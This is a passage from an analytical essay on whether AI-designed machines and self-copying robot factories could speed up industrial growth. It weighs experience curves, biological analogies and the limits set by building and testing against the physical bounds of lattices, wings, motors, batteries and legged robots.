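| Chemical industries | 1–10 | 7–50% | output |

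Davidson and Hadshar regard the chips as an outlier, and judge from these figures that the number of robots will double one to five times before the cost of making a robot halves. A robot that costs half as much takes half the resources to copy, so the stock of robots then grows twice as fast.

They estimate how far this could go by calculating how many robots the Earth could power. The Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If 5 per cent of it ran humanoid robots that used 100 watts each, like a human body, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 10⁵, so the number could grow by a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. With k = 3, the cost halves every three doublings and falls a thousandfold in total, and the doubling time falls from about a year to a few hours. The doubling time falls to a few days with k = 5 and to less than a second with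 k = 1.

The last result is absurd because the method sets no minimum doubling time. The middle case has the same fault. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on, so the total never exceeds six years. After that, the formula gives an infinite number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar add a maximum speed, but they take it from biology.

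The cost of materials is one limit on how cheap machines can become. One estimate puts the cost of a humanoid today at about $100,000, so a thousandfold reduction would bring it to $100. At current prices, that would not buy the aluminium, copper and battery cells in a 70 kg machine. Automated mines and smelters could make these materials cheaper, but turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, so the materials would still have a minimum cost.

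Their starting point also looks too low. As Binder notes, a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and manufacturers have built roughly three billion cars, weighing more than four billion tonnes. At 70 kg each, the 10¹⁴ robots would weigh seven trillion tonnes, about 1,600 times as much. If experience with car parts counts, the factor of a billion shrinks to a little over a thousand. With k = 3, copying then becomes about ten times as fast, taking about a month instead of a year. This correction is crude, but I-beams, gears and electric motors clearly don't restart their learning curves when a factory puts them into a robot.

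Nobody knows how much of the fall in costs comes from increased production. If output grows steadily by 20 per cent a year while costs fall steadily by 5 per cent a year for an unrelated reason, such as university research, a plot of cost against cumulative output will still show a perfect experience curve. Bloom and colleagues' figures are about research spending, and Davidson and Hadshar apply them by assuming that total robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. AI systems might do research much faster than that, and costs would then fall sooner than the calculation implies. But if engineers learn mainly by making things, more research without more production would achieve less.

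An experience curve also measures cost, which can fall for decades while performance hardly improves. Commercial solar panels turned less than a tenth of sunlight into electricity in the 1970s and turn a little over a fifth into electricity now. That improvement explains a factor of two or three in the 500-fold fall in price. Cheaper materials, thinner cells and larger factories account for the rest. So the curves are better evidence for much cheaper machines than for much more efficient ones.

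### What organisms show

Living things copy themselves faster than any factory. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest copying time for a bacterium at about 500 seconds. Davidson and Hadshar rely more on animals, because a useful machine needs complicated behaviour and bacteria have no brains. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days at 29 °C and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population could double in a little over a day. Rat populations take about six weeks to double in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations could double in days or weeks at the fastest.

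*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an 80,000 Hours podcast, uses the same analogy. Its introduction suggests that an economy that machines run by themselves could copy itself every few months, and that this may be a conservative estimate because some complex organisms copy themselves in days.

Small machines also have an advantage that doesn't depend on biology. If a robot arm is shrunk to a thousandth of its length and its hand still moves at 1 m/s, it finishes each movement in a thousandth of the time. Arms of both sizes can carry loads in proportion to their own mass, so the small arm also moves its own weight in material in a thousandth of the time. On this reasoning, a factory full of tiny arms could handle enough material to build a copy of itself far sooner. Davidson and Hadshar add that small objects have more surface area for their mass, so they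 can take in material faster.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside nerve cells by walking along fibres. Kinesin takes up to 200 steps a second, but each step is only about 8 nanometres long, so at that rate it would need about a week to travel one metre. Small machines are good at rearranging material that is already close by, but something else has to bring the material to them.

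Organisms depend on such deliveries. Bacteria grow fastest in a broth of ready-made sugars and amino acids, and laboratory flies eat food that people prepare for them. A population that doubles every day needs its food supply to double every day. With unlimited food, one bacterium that copied itself every 500 seconds would have descendants outweighing the Earth in less than 19 hours. A robot factory has to start from ore, and its growth has to include the mines and smelters.

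Algae come closer to a fair comparison because they live on sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. The fastest of them double every couple of hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) explains that they couldn't power an economy because they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a similar problem with their flies, which cannot follow arbitrary instructions, so nobody could direct a swarm of them to assemble a lathe.

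Davidson and Hadshar argue that evolution, a blind process, is unlikely to have reached the limits of physical ability, yet they take the speed of evolved organisms as the upper limit for robots. A well-designed machine might be faster than a fly. But evolution does sometimes get close to a physical limit. According to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?*, the physicist Jeremy England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off at most about six times as much heat as the second law of thermodynamics requires when it copies itself. A perfect redesign could therefore cut that heat by at most a factor of about six.

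The analogy shows that no law of physics forbids a complex object from copying itself in a day. It is weak evidence that the same object could also cast steel, and the forecast of weekly doubling depends on machines that can do both.

### Changing the goal

A bound applies to a stated goal, and designers can change the goal. Engineers usually design equipment to last for decades, which makes it heavier than a shorter-lived machine needs to be. Suppose a steel part must be 2 mm thick to carry its load, and rust removes 0.1 mm a year. A part that has to last 25 years must start at 4.5 mm. One that has to last a year can start at 2.1 mm and weigh less than half as much. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* applies this idea to solar panels that have to last one year instead of 25.

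The thin part needs replacing every year, so it uses about twelve times as much steel per year of service. That makes it a bad choice in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year. But if the economy doubles every year, the owner can reinvest a machine's output and have twice as much a year later. Output a year from now is therefore worth half as much as output today, and output ten years from now is worth a thousandth. The first year of service then provides half of the durable part's total value. The thin part provides the same value for 47 per cent of the steel, so the two are about equally good. If the economy doubles every three months, the first year provides 94 per cent of the value, and the thin part is much better.

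The argument is therefore partly circular as a reason to expect fast growth. Disposable machines help an economy grow quickly, but they are worth building only if it is already growing quickly or its owners are sure that it will. In today's economy, where someone has to pay for each replacement and its installation, durable machines are usually the better choice.

Designing for rapid copying can also make a machine worse by other measures. A solar farm needs power converters to raise the voltage so that electricity can travel a long way through thin wires. Engineers today would choose silicon carbide switches for these converters, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* therefore specifies ordinary silicon switches, which make the converter's magnetic core about 2.7 times as heavy.

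## The case that building and testing set the limit

However good a design is, somebody has to build the machine and test it. Some people expect this to hold AI back before physics does. They can accept that machines are far from their physical limits and that AI systems will be excellent designers, and still expect progress to wait for prototypes, suppliers and test results.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives a general version of the argument. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that think better than Nobel Prize winners and 10 to 100 times faster than people, but he lists five factors that would limit them: the speed of the outside world, including in hardware and materials science; missing data; systems too chaotic to predict; laws and habits that restrict what people can do; and physical laws, which are absolute. He compares their position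 to that of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to how AI abilities come to affect society. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe limits on the speed of four stages: developing an ability, turning it into a product, users learning the product, and organisations and laws adapting to it. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

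Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes this case about humanoid robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that they are more than ten years from their first profitable use, even with minimal dexterity. He expects researchers to need years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and then years more to produce robots useful to customers.

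### How much faster a development cycle can get

Suppose a company takes ten months to get from one version of a machine to the next, with six months of design and four of building and testing. If an AI system makes the design work instantaneous, the four months remain, and the cycle is 2.5 times as fast. In general, if building and testing take a share b of the cycle and design becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

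1/(b + (1 − b)/s).

As s grows, the speedup approaches 1/b. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly be divided among many processors. With b = 0.4, designing twice as fast speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1.4, ten times as fast by 2.2, and a hundred times as fast by 2.46. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement.

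The 40 per cent is only an illustration, and the maximum speed-up depends heavily on it. If building and testing take a tenth of the cycle, the maximum is 10 times, but if they take four-fifths, it is 1.25 times. A plastic phone case is probably near the first figure, and an aircraft engine, which regulators won't certify without long tests, is probably much nearer the second.

If development cycles had run 2.5 times as fast and each had brought the same gain, the 41 years of improvement in American cars' fuel economy would have taken about 16. But an economy would need a far larger speedup to double every few weeks, so forecasts of such growth also depend on much faster building and testing.

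The formula covers one cycle, but a better designer may also need fewer cycles. If a machine that took five ten-month cycles now takes two four-month cycles, the project takes 8 months instead of 50, a speedup of more than six times. The argument that testing sets the limit therefore depends on how many rounds are still needed, as well as on how long each one takes.

### What the building and testing consist of

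Workshops never make a part exactly to size, so the designer sets a tolerance, which is the error they agree to accept. The steel tube that can push with 1,000 newtons needs walls 0.16 millimetres thick. If the workshop can only get the thickness right to within 0.05 millimetres, the designer has to ask for 0.21 millimetres so that even the thinnest tube holds. The average tube then weighs 105 grams instead of 80. A workshop that is accurate to 0.01 millimetres would bring the weight down to 85 grams. Better design could not achieve that saving without more accurate machine tools.

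A prototype also can't be finished until its last part arrives. If it needs 40 parts from outside suppliers, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is only 13 per cent. A designer can reduce the delay by using fewer parts or more common ones, but this rules out some designs that would have performed better.

Some tests take a long time because they measure wear. A gearbox that has to last 20,000 hours needs more than two years of testing at its normal load, even if it runs day and night. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the gearbox. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of the load, so doubling the load wears it out in an eighth of the time, or about 15 weeks. But overloading can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and it can miss slow ones such as corrosion.

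Testing a smaller version is cheaper, but the results may not carry over. Brooks points out that a humanoid robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it topples, its centre of mass drops twice as far, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. So even if a half-size robot is safe to stand next to, that is little evidence that the full-size one is. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks.

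### Testing many prototypes at once

The most direct reply is to build many prototypes at once. Amodei, writing about biology, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. He argues that experiments and hardware design involve delays and need a minimum number of rounds, though researchers may be able to run many experiments in parallel within each round.

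How much this helps depends on what engineers learn between rounds. Suppose they want the thinnest wall that survives a test, and there are 1,024 possible thicknesses. If they test one prototype at a time, each result halves the remaining range, so they need ten rounds. If they test three at once, at evenly spaced thicknesses, each round cuts the range to a quarter. The table assumes that design takes no time and that each round of building and testing takes four months.

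| Rounds | Prototypes in each round | Prototypes in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 months |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 20 months |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 8 months |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 4 months |

Halving the time from 40 months to 20 takes five extra prototypes, but halving it from 8 months to 4 takes 961. Parallel testing is therefore a good way to remove most of the delay when prototypes are cheap, but it needs too many prototypes to be a good way to remove the rest.

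Parallel testing works best when engineers know beforehand what they want to find out. If the first round reveals an unexpected fault, such as a wire that rubs through, they can't plan the second round until they have seen it. A fault that the simulator ignores may affect every design in a batch, and then a larger batch only produces more failures. Parallel testing also can't replace a wear test. Running 100 gearboxes for 200 hours each adds up to 20,000 hours, but no gearbox runs long enough to wear out.

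### Better simulators and automated workshops

A better simulator reduces the number of prototypes that engineers need. If one in ten designs that pass in simulation works when built, they need to build ten on average to get one that works. If half work, they need to build two. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that convincing simulations would count against his view, as would AI systems that learned from games and then did well at messier real tasks. Much of his argument is about the consequences of errors, which are minor when an AI system writes a research report but often serious when it acts in the world.

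Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* also treats simulation as the deciding factor. Its example is an AI system that has to arrange the magnets in a robot's shoulder while balancing strength against weight, durability and ease of manufacture. If a simulator can predict all of these properties, intelligence alone can solve hardware design. The article is skeptical that one can, because models of new materials need experimental data and a simulation is an imperfect substitute for a month of hard use.

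Engineers can already simulate the magnetic field in a motor or the stress in a steel beam accurately, because the equations are well known and the material properties are easy to measure. Friction, wear, glue and dirt are much harder to simulate, and they cause many of the failures that testing finds. An AI system can learn to predict them from test results, but somebody has to run those tests first. This suggests that simulators will replace most tests of familiar machines well before they replace tests of unfamiliar ones.

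Robots could also do the building and testing. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter argued that humanlike robots could run real-life experiments at least ten times as fast as people do. If one of the four months of building and testing goes to work that cannot be sped up, such as wear tests and curing parts, and robots do the rest ten times as fast, building and testing would take 1.3 months. With instantaneous design, the whole cycle would also take 1.3 months instead of the original ten, making it almost eight times as fast.

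This reply is strong in the long run but weaker at the beginning, because people first have to develop and build the robots that run the workshop. A reader of Inference Magazine suggested that people would at first do the physical work of research and build the factories, because the robots would be too few and not good enough. Better robots would then speed up work on the next ones, until the process no longer needed people. Amodei likewise expects other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. On this view, building and testing determine when fast progress starts more than how fast it eventually becomes.

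### How manufacturing narrows the choice of designs

Manufacturing also limits which designs are worth considering. Topology optimisation shows this because it can put material anywhere. It divides the available space into small cells and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then simulates the load, calculates how much each cell adds to the stiffness, and moves material from the cells that add little to those that add more. It repeats these steps until the shape stops changing.

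A flat grid of 100 by 100 cells, each either empty or solid, allows about 10^3,010 possible shapes. If the workshop can only make shapes from blocks of five by five cells, about 10^120 remain. Most of the excluded shapes are useless scatterings of dots, so the restriction matters only if it rules out the best shape. It hardly affects a two-bar bracket, which is easy to make, but it does affect the fine networks of curved members that are the lightest designs for many other problems.

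Joints are another reason such nets are rarely worth building. Suppose the bars of a frame weigh 100 + 400/n grams in total, where n is the number of bars, so that their weight approaches a lower bound of 100 grams as n grows. Suppose also that each bar adds one gram of bolts and plates. The whole frame is then lightest with 20 bars, at 140 grams, and weighs 150 with either 10 or 40. No algorithm can get below 140 grams with these joints, but a workshop that makes joints half as heavy lowers the minimum to about 128 grams, with 28 bars.

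According to Winn, in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, optimised designs sometimes have eight or more beams meeting at one point, which is hard to make. Car and aircraft makers have taken up topology optimisation, but designers of buildings and bridges use it less, partly because they don't trust results they can't influence. MIT researchers led by Dat Ha and Josephine Carstensen therefore built a system that asks the engineer for feedback during the run. A machine-learning model predicts which regions the engineer will want to change. The engineer makes them thicker or thinner, and the algorithm continues.

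Winn reports that this made the structures easier to manufacture and raised their linear buckling load by 39 per cent, while adding only 15 seconds to the total design time. The linear buckling load is the calculated load at which a perfectly straight, idealised structure would buckle. Real structures have small flaws and often buckle at lower loads, and Winn mentions no physical tests. The researchers also trained the model on artificial examples of feedback rather than records of changes engineers had made.

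A 39 per cent gain from thickening and thinning a few regions suggests that the automatic run gave too little weight to buckling. If so, the engineer helped by knowing about a requirement that nobody had put into the problem. An AI system could learn many such requirements, including which joints a workshop can make. It would then stop proposing designs the workshop can't make, but this wouldn't expand what the workshop can make.

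### Robot hands

Hands are the clearest example of hardware that may limit robots. Two-fingered grippers have been the standard robot hand since the 1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of these and similar grippers. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. Inference Magazine compares human and robot hands, using figures from the newsletter Construction Physics.

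| Hand | Weight it can lift | Touch sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Average man's hand | 20 kg or more | about 17,000 |
| NASA's Robonaut 2 | 9 kg | not given |
| Shadow dexterous hand | 4 kg | not given |
| Unitree robot hand | not given | 94 |

Touch may matter more than strength. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took four times as long, though she could still see and feel forces in her muscles. Brooks adds that engineers have good ways to record sound and images but not touch, so companies that train robots on videos of people working leave out information the robots need.

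Inference Magazine concludes that even perfect software couldn't make today's robots do everything people do. Better robot hands need new hardware, such as the force-sensitive skins and artificial muscles that ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding. AI systems could help design these, but researchers would still have to build them and test how long they last.

Binder disagrees, writing that "hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." People have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In all of these cases the person's skill makes up for the limits of the hardware, and Binder expects AI systems to do the same. A reader of Inference Magazine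 similarly argued that because people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, a very capable AI system should manage it too.

This is a good argument that existing hardware can do much skilled work. It is weaker on speed and cost, since Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. But a slow robot could still be useful. One that takes four times as long as a person but runs all 168 hours of the week does about as much as someone who works 40 hours. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock. At a quarter of the speed, it would take about 24 weeks, which is still a very good investment. Durability matters more than speed here, because a hand that breaks every few weeks adds repair costs and interrupts the work.

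Brooks and Binder also disagree less than they appear to. Brooks criticises the idea that humanoids will take over existing jobs without any change to the work. He expects plenty of useful robots within 15 years, with wheels, grippers, suction cups and up to three arms. He has a commercial interest in this, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He also notes that soft packaging and suction cups developed together, so robots can now pick up many parcels without fingers. Binder likewise expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms. If companies can change the work to suit simple hands, their robots need far less dexterity, but rebuilding and testing production lines also takes time.

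Brooks also doesn't expect prices to fall far. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift what people lift, so prices might fall fourfold. This assumes that price depends mainly on size. Solar equipment became about 500 times cheaper largely through cheaper materials and larger factories, so a fourfold limit on shrinking machines doesn't imply the same limit on price cuts.

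### Four questions on which the positions part

People who think physics leaves little to gain, people who expect much better machines, and people who expect building and testing to set the limit disagree on four questions of fact:

- **How far are present machines from their physical bounds?** If the answer is a few per cent for most machines that matter, neither better designers nor faster testing can achieve much. The comparison has to cover more than efficiency.
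- **What does automatic design achieve once somebody builds the result?** Large gains in simulation support the optimists only if most of them survive in real machines. If they don't, the number of rounds of testing stays high.
- **Can new materials raise the limits?** Today's materials set many of the bounds that pessimists cite. AI systems may find better ones, but a promising crystal on a computer still has to become something that a factory can make by the tonne.
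- **How fast can factories copy machines?** Explosive growth needs robots, mines, smelters and power plants that multiply together. The time this takes depends on energy, raw materials and construction as well as on the machines' design.

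## How close present machines are to their physical bounds

Engineers can measure how far a machine is from its physical bound when they know the bound, as they do for the stiffness of a lattice or the energy in a battery. Walking on level ground has no minimum energy above zero, so the best comparison for a walking machine is an animal.

### Lattices

Some lattices already reach the Hashin–Shtrikman bound on the stiffness of porous materials, though printed lattices long fell far short of it. In *Plate-nanolattices at the theoretical limit of stiffness and strength*, Crook, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report that lattices made of bars reach around 25 per cent of that bound and around 20 per cent of the matching bound on strength. A bar resists pulling only along its length, so much of the material in a bar lattice carries little of any given load. A plate resists pulling in every direction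 within its plane. In *Mechanical metamaterials at the theoretical limit of isotropic elastic stiffness*, Berger, Wadley and McMeeking (2017) worked out an arrangement of plates that should reach the stiffness bound.

Plates are harder to print than bars because they close off the cells and trap raw material inside. Crook and colleagues hardened a resin with a focused laser, left holes 100 to 160 nanometres wide in the plates so that the unhardened resin could drain out, and baked the structure at 900 °C to turn it into carbon. The walls were 150 to 260 nanometres thick. In compression tests, samples that were at least 37.5 per cent solid reached the stiffness bound.

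That result depends on the stiffness of the solid carbon, for which published values range from 41 to 62 GPa. The stiffest sample measured 21.6 GPa and was at most 57.5 per cent solid. If the carbon's stiffness is 62 GPa, the sample reached at least 86 per cent of the bound. If it is 41 GPa, the sample would be about 30 per cent above the bound, so the carbon in its walls was probably stiffer than that. Samples with more empty space did worse because their walls warped in the oven and then buckled under load.

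Singh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of Novel Isotropic Metamaterials at the Hashin-Shtrikman Stiffness Limit*, used a neural network to find the plate directions. Earlier researchers had guessed a geometry and then adjusted the thickness of its plates. Singh and colleagues instead wrote down the equations that a set of plates must satisfy to be equally stiff in all directions, and trained the network to reduce the error in those equations. With five plates or fewer, the network found no solution. With six, it found the directions of the faces of a dodecahedron, and with seven, it rediscovered a known design.

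The six-plate samples were made of steel foil 0.05 millimetres thick, welded layer on layer, with each layer cut by laser. At 45 per cent solid, they had 86 to 100 per cent of the maximum possible stiffness, depending on the direction of the load. The neural network's lattices were no stiffer than the best human designs, and in simulation most were somewhat less stiff because the method chose the directions of the plates but not their positions, so some plates met at a kink and bent there. The simulated six-plate lattice reached 90 per cent of the bound at 40 per cent solid but only 73 per cent at 10 per cent solid.

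Most of the remaining room for improvement is in low-density lattices, because only light lattices save weight, but these are hard to manufacture. According to Crook and colleagues, a plate lattice that is 10 per cent solid needs walls less than a hundredth as thick as its cells are wide. The steel-foil process cannot make plates thinner than 0.20 millimetres, so each cell would have to be more than 20 millimetres across, but the machine cannot build parts taller than 15 millimetres.

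### Which lattice gains survive at full size

A bar lattice can't reach the stiffness bound, but its open cells make it easier to print in quantity. In *Ultrahigh Specific Strength by Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Nanolattices*, Serles, Yeo and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm choose the outline of each bar. They simulated 400 lattices with random outlines and fitted a statistical model to the results. Bayesian optimisation then used the model to choose another 100 designs, picking a promising or informative outline each time and updating the model after each simulation. On a combined measure of stiffness for weight, the best random design beat a lattice of uniform bars by 7 per cent, and the best optimised design beat it by 42 per cent.

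The printed lattices did even better, with up to 68 per cent more stiffness and up to 118 per cent more strength than uniform-bar lattices of the same density. The simulations did not model breakage, but most of the optimised designs had less material in the middle of the bars and more at the joints, where uniform bars tend to fail first.

Even so, these lattices are well below the strength bound, which Crook and colleagues give as

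σ/σ_s ≤ 2d/√(4 + 11(1 − d)/3),

where σ is the strength of the lattice, σ_s that of the solid and d the share that is solid. The strongest optimised lattice for its weight was roughly 13 per cent solid. At that density the bound allows about three-quarters of the solid's specific strength. Serles and colleagues put the specific strength of very thin carbon at nearly 10 MPa·m³/kg, so the bound is about 7.5. They measured 2.03, or 27 per cent of it.

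Part of their strength came from size rather than shape. Halving the thickness of the bars from 600 to 300 nanometres raised strength by up to 79 per cent and stiffness by up to 75 per cent, because thinner bars turn into purer and better-ordered carbon in the oven. The same shape built with bars a millimetre thick would lose that gain. The gain from the shape itself doesn't depend on size, so it should remain at larger sizes in any material that a workshop can form accurately enough.

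The other way to make something large is to print many more of the tiny cells. Serles and colleagues used 49 laser spots at once to print 18.75 million cells in under two days, making a piece with a volume of 14.3 cubic millimetres. At that speed, one printer would need nearly 400 years to make a litre. The piece came out 13 per cent denser than designed, and the researchers acknowledge that it did not fully match the performance of the small samples. It held more than a million times its own weight, but for an object this light and a few millimetres tall, a million times its weight produces a stress of less than 8 MPa, about 2 per cent of the strength of the small samples.

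*Irregular Metamaterial Networks* (2026) explains that with every 3D-printing method, finer detail means smaller samples. It suggests self-assembly, in which the material forms its own pattern, for making pieces centimetres or even a metre across with walls thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre. Robots can also assemble large lattices from ready-made blocks, as in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025), whose lattices weigh about 82 kilograms per cubic metre. That paper aims to beat a stiffness proportional to the square of the density. For a lattice that is 10 per cent solid, this target is 1 per cent of the solid's stiffness, while the bound is 5.3 per cent.

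### Aircraft wings

A design that is much better than other lattices may be only slightly better than the structures that engineers use now. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) describes a topology optimisation of the inside of a full-size airliner wing, and estimates that the result would weigh 2 to 5 per cent less than current designs. That would save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel a year for each aeroplane.

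Slides on the same project by Aage, Sigmund and colleagues (2016), *TopWing*, describe the calculation. The team divided a 28-metre wing into about 1.1 billion cells, each at most 0.8 centimetres across, and fixed its outer shape. They applied the air pressure at two flight angles and the load from the engine, and the algorithm moved material until the wing was as stiff as possible for its weight. The calculation took one to five days on 8,000 processor cores. Like conventional wings, the optimised wing had spars, which run along the wing, and ribs, which run across it.

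The 2 to 5 per cent is an estimate for a wing that nobody has built, and it is probably optimistic for this problem. The calculation ignored buckling, vibration and the way a wing bends in the airflow, which changes the load on it. It also used three sets of loads, while aviation standards require checks against more than 100. Adding requirements can never make the best design lighter. In 2016 Aage and colleagues expected industry to use the method "in a few decades".

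The calculation suggests that, after a century of engineering, rearranging the metal inside a conventional wing can improve it by only a few per cent. Wings already consist mostly of thin plates that carry load along their surface, the same feature that makes plate lattices so stiff. The calculation doesn't bound aeroplanes in general, because a designer could also change the outer shape or the material.

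### Motors

Electric motors are near their bound in efficiency, at 90 per cent or more, but nobody has an equally clear bound for how much power or torque a kilogram of motor can deliver. YASA (2025), a British motor company, reports the highest recent power figure for its own 12.7 kg prototype, which reached a short-term peak of 750 kW, or 59 kW/kg. A few months earlier, a slightly heavier version had reached 42 kW/kg on a less powerful test rig, which may have limited the result.

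The prototype is an axial-flux motor, in which the magnets sit on a flat disc facing the coils. In the more common radial-flux motor, the magnets sit on a cylinder inside the coils. According to electrive's *Yasa surpasses its own record in motor power density* (2025), YASA's chief executive claims the prototype has three times the performance density of the leading radial-flux motors. YASA calls the record unofficial and estimates the motor's continuous power at 350 to 400 kW.

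Heat in the windings probably explains the difference between the peak and continuous figures. If the motor runs at the same speed in both cases, the peak takes twice the torque and produces about four times as much heat as the motor can get rid of, so the motor cannot sustain it. Better cooling would raise the continuous figure without changing the magnets.

Power per kilogram is also a poor measure of how useful a motor is in a robot's leg. Power is torque times speed, so a motor can deliver a lot of power with little torque by spinning fast. *What Materials for an Electrical Motor with a High-Power Density?* (2025) sets a target of 12 kW/kg in steady running for a 100 kW motor at 10,000 revolutions per minute. Such a motor would weigh 8.3 kg and produce 95 newton-metres of torque, or 11.5 per kilogram. If it drove a knee directly at 10 radians per second (about one and a half turns per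 second), the same torque would yield only 115 watts per kilogram.

Torque per kilogram is therefore the better measure for legs. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden et al., 2024) estimates that a motor without gears can reach at most about 25 N·m/kg, because its iron can carry only so much magnetic flux. The T-Motor U8, which robot builders commonly use, reaches 14 N·m/kg, or 56 per cent of that limit. The limit applies to one family of designs, and it rises if the designer can place the magnets further from the axle.

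A gearbox can raise a motor's torque per kilogram above the ceiling. The leg motors of one version of MIT's Cheetah robot reach 86 N·m/kg with gears that slow the motor by a factor of 5.8. But the gears also make the rotor, the spinning part of the motor, harder to speed up or slow down from outside, in proportion to the square of the gear ratio. When a foot hits the ground, the rotor therefore resists as if it were 34 times as heavy as without gears. With a ratio of 100, which is common in robot arms, it would resist as if it were 10,000 times as heavy. Burden and colleagues explain that such impacts happen faster than a motor can react, so some energy is inevitably lost.

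### Batteries

Burden and colleagues list batteries from four legged robots built between 2014 and 2018, which held 155 to 217 Wh/kg. The chemistry of cells with a cobalt-oxide cathode allows about 380 Wh/kg, so if those batteries used that cathode, they reached 41 to 57 per cent of the limit. A good cell today, at 250 Wh/kg, reaches 66 per cent. The rest of the cell's mass takes no part in the reaction. The table gives a rough mass budget for one square metre of a single layer in such a cell, with typical thicknesses.

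| Component | Mass | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium cobalt oxide | 200 g | reacts |
| Graphite | 81 g | reacts, apart from about 7 g of spare |
| Glue and conducting powder | 11 g | holds the coatings together |
| Aluminium and copper foil | 56 g | carries the current out |
| Electrolyte and separator | 54 g | lets lithium through but not electrons |
| Casing and terminals | 25 g | keeps out air and moisture |

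The layer stores 104 Wh and weighs 427 g, which gives 244 Wh/kg. Removing everything that doesn't react would raise the figure to 380 Wh/kg, but the cell would no longer work. Doubling the thickness of the coatings is more realistic. The same foil and separator then serve twice as much reacting material, and the cell reaches about 265 Wh/kg, a gain of 9 per cent. But the lithium has to travel twice as far through the coating, which takes about four times as long, so the cell charges and discharges more slowly.

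Robots may be able to give up some battery power in exchange for more stored energy. Burden and colleagues cite a 3 kg battery for the 45 kg Cheetah of 2018 that can discharge fully in 72 seconds, delivering over 32 kW. Walking at 1 m/s with a cost of transport of 0.5 takes about 220 watts. Jumping takes much more, but probably not 150 times more for long. Matching the cells to this lower power demand, and packing them better, might add 10 or 20 per cent to the energy per kilogram, but a severalfold increase would need a different chemistry.

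### Running animals and running robots

Whole robots are much further from what is possible than most of their parts are. The 91 kg humanoid WANDERER had a cost of transport of 2.74 in 2015, eight times the 0.34 of a person walking at an easy pace. Cornell's Ranger, by contrast, was designed to set range records and walked 65 km on one charge in 2011. Burden and colleagues estimate that batteries made up 23 per cent of its mass. If those batteries held 190 Wh/kg, the average for the other robots, the range formula gives a cost of transport of about 0.25. Ranger walked slowly on a flat track and could do little else, so it shows that motors and batteries allow efficient walking, but not that a useful robot can walk as efficiently.

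Animals are also faster. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) compares the top speeds and body masses of mammals and four-legged robots, and finds the robots still significantly slower, although their motors already beat muscle in peak torque and in power per kilogram. To find out why, Burden and colleagues compared the parts one by one. Some of their results are:

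| Part | Animals | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 (fat) | 0.2 (battery), 2.7 (petrol and engine) |
| Power from the energy source (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 10.9 (battery), 0.2 (petrol engine) |
| Specific strength of the frame (kPa·m³/kg) | under 90 (bone, insect shell) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Peak torque of muscle or motor (N·m/kg) | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Power of muscle or motor (W/kg) | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 |
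| Number of force and stretch sensors | 100–10,000 | about 10 |
| Neurons, or their equivalent on a chip | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

The robots' parts equal or beat the animals' in most rows. *Why animals can outrun robots* therefore concludes that animals outrun robots because their parts work together better. In CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024), Jayaram, an engineer on the study, calls the result "kind of upsetting" after 200 years of intense engineering.

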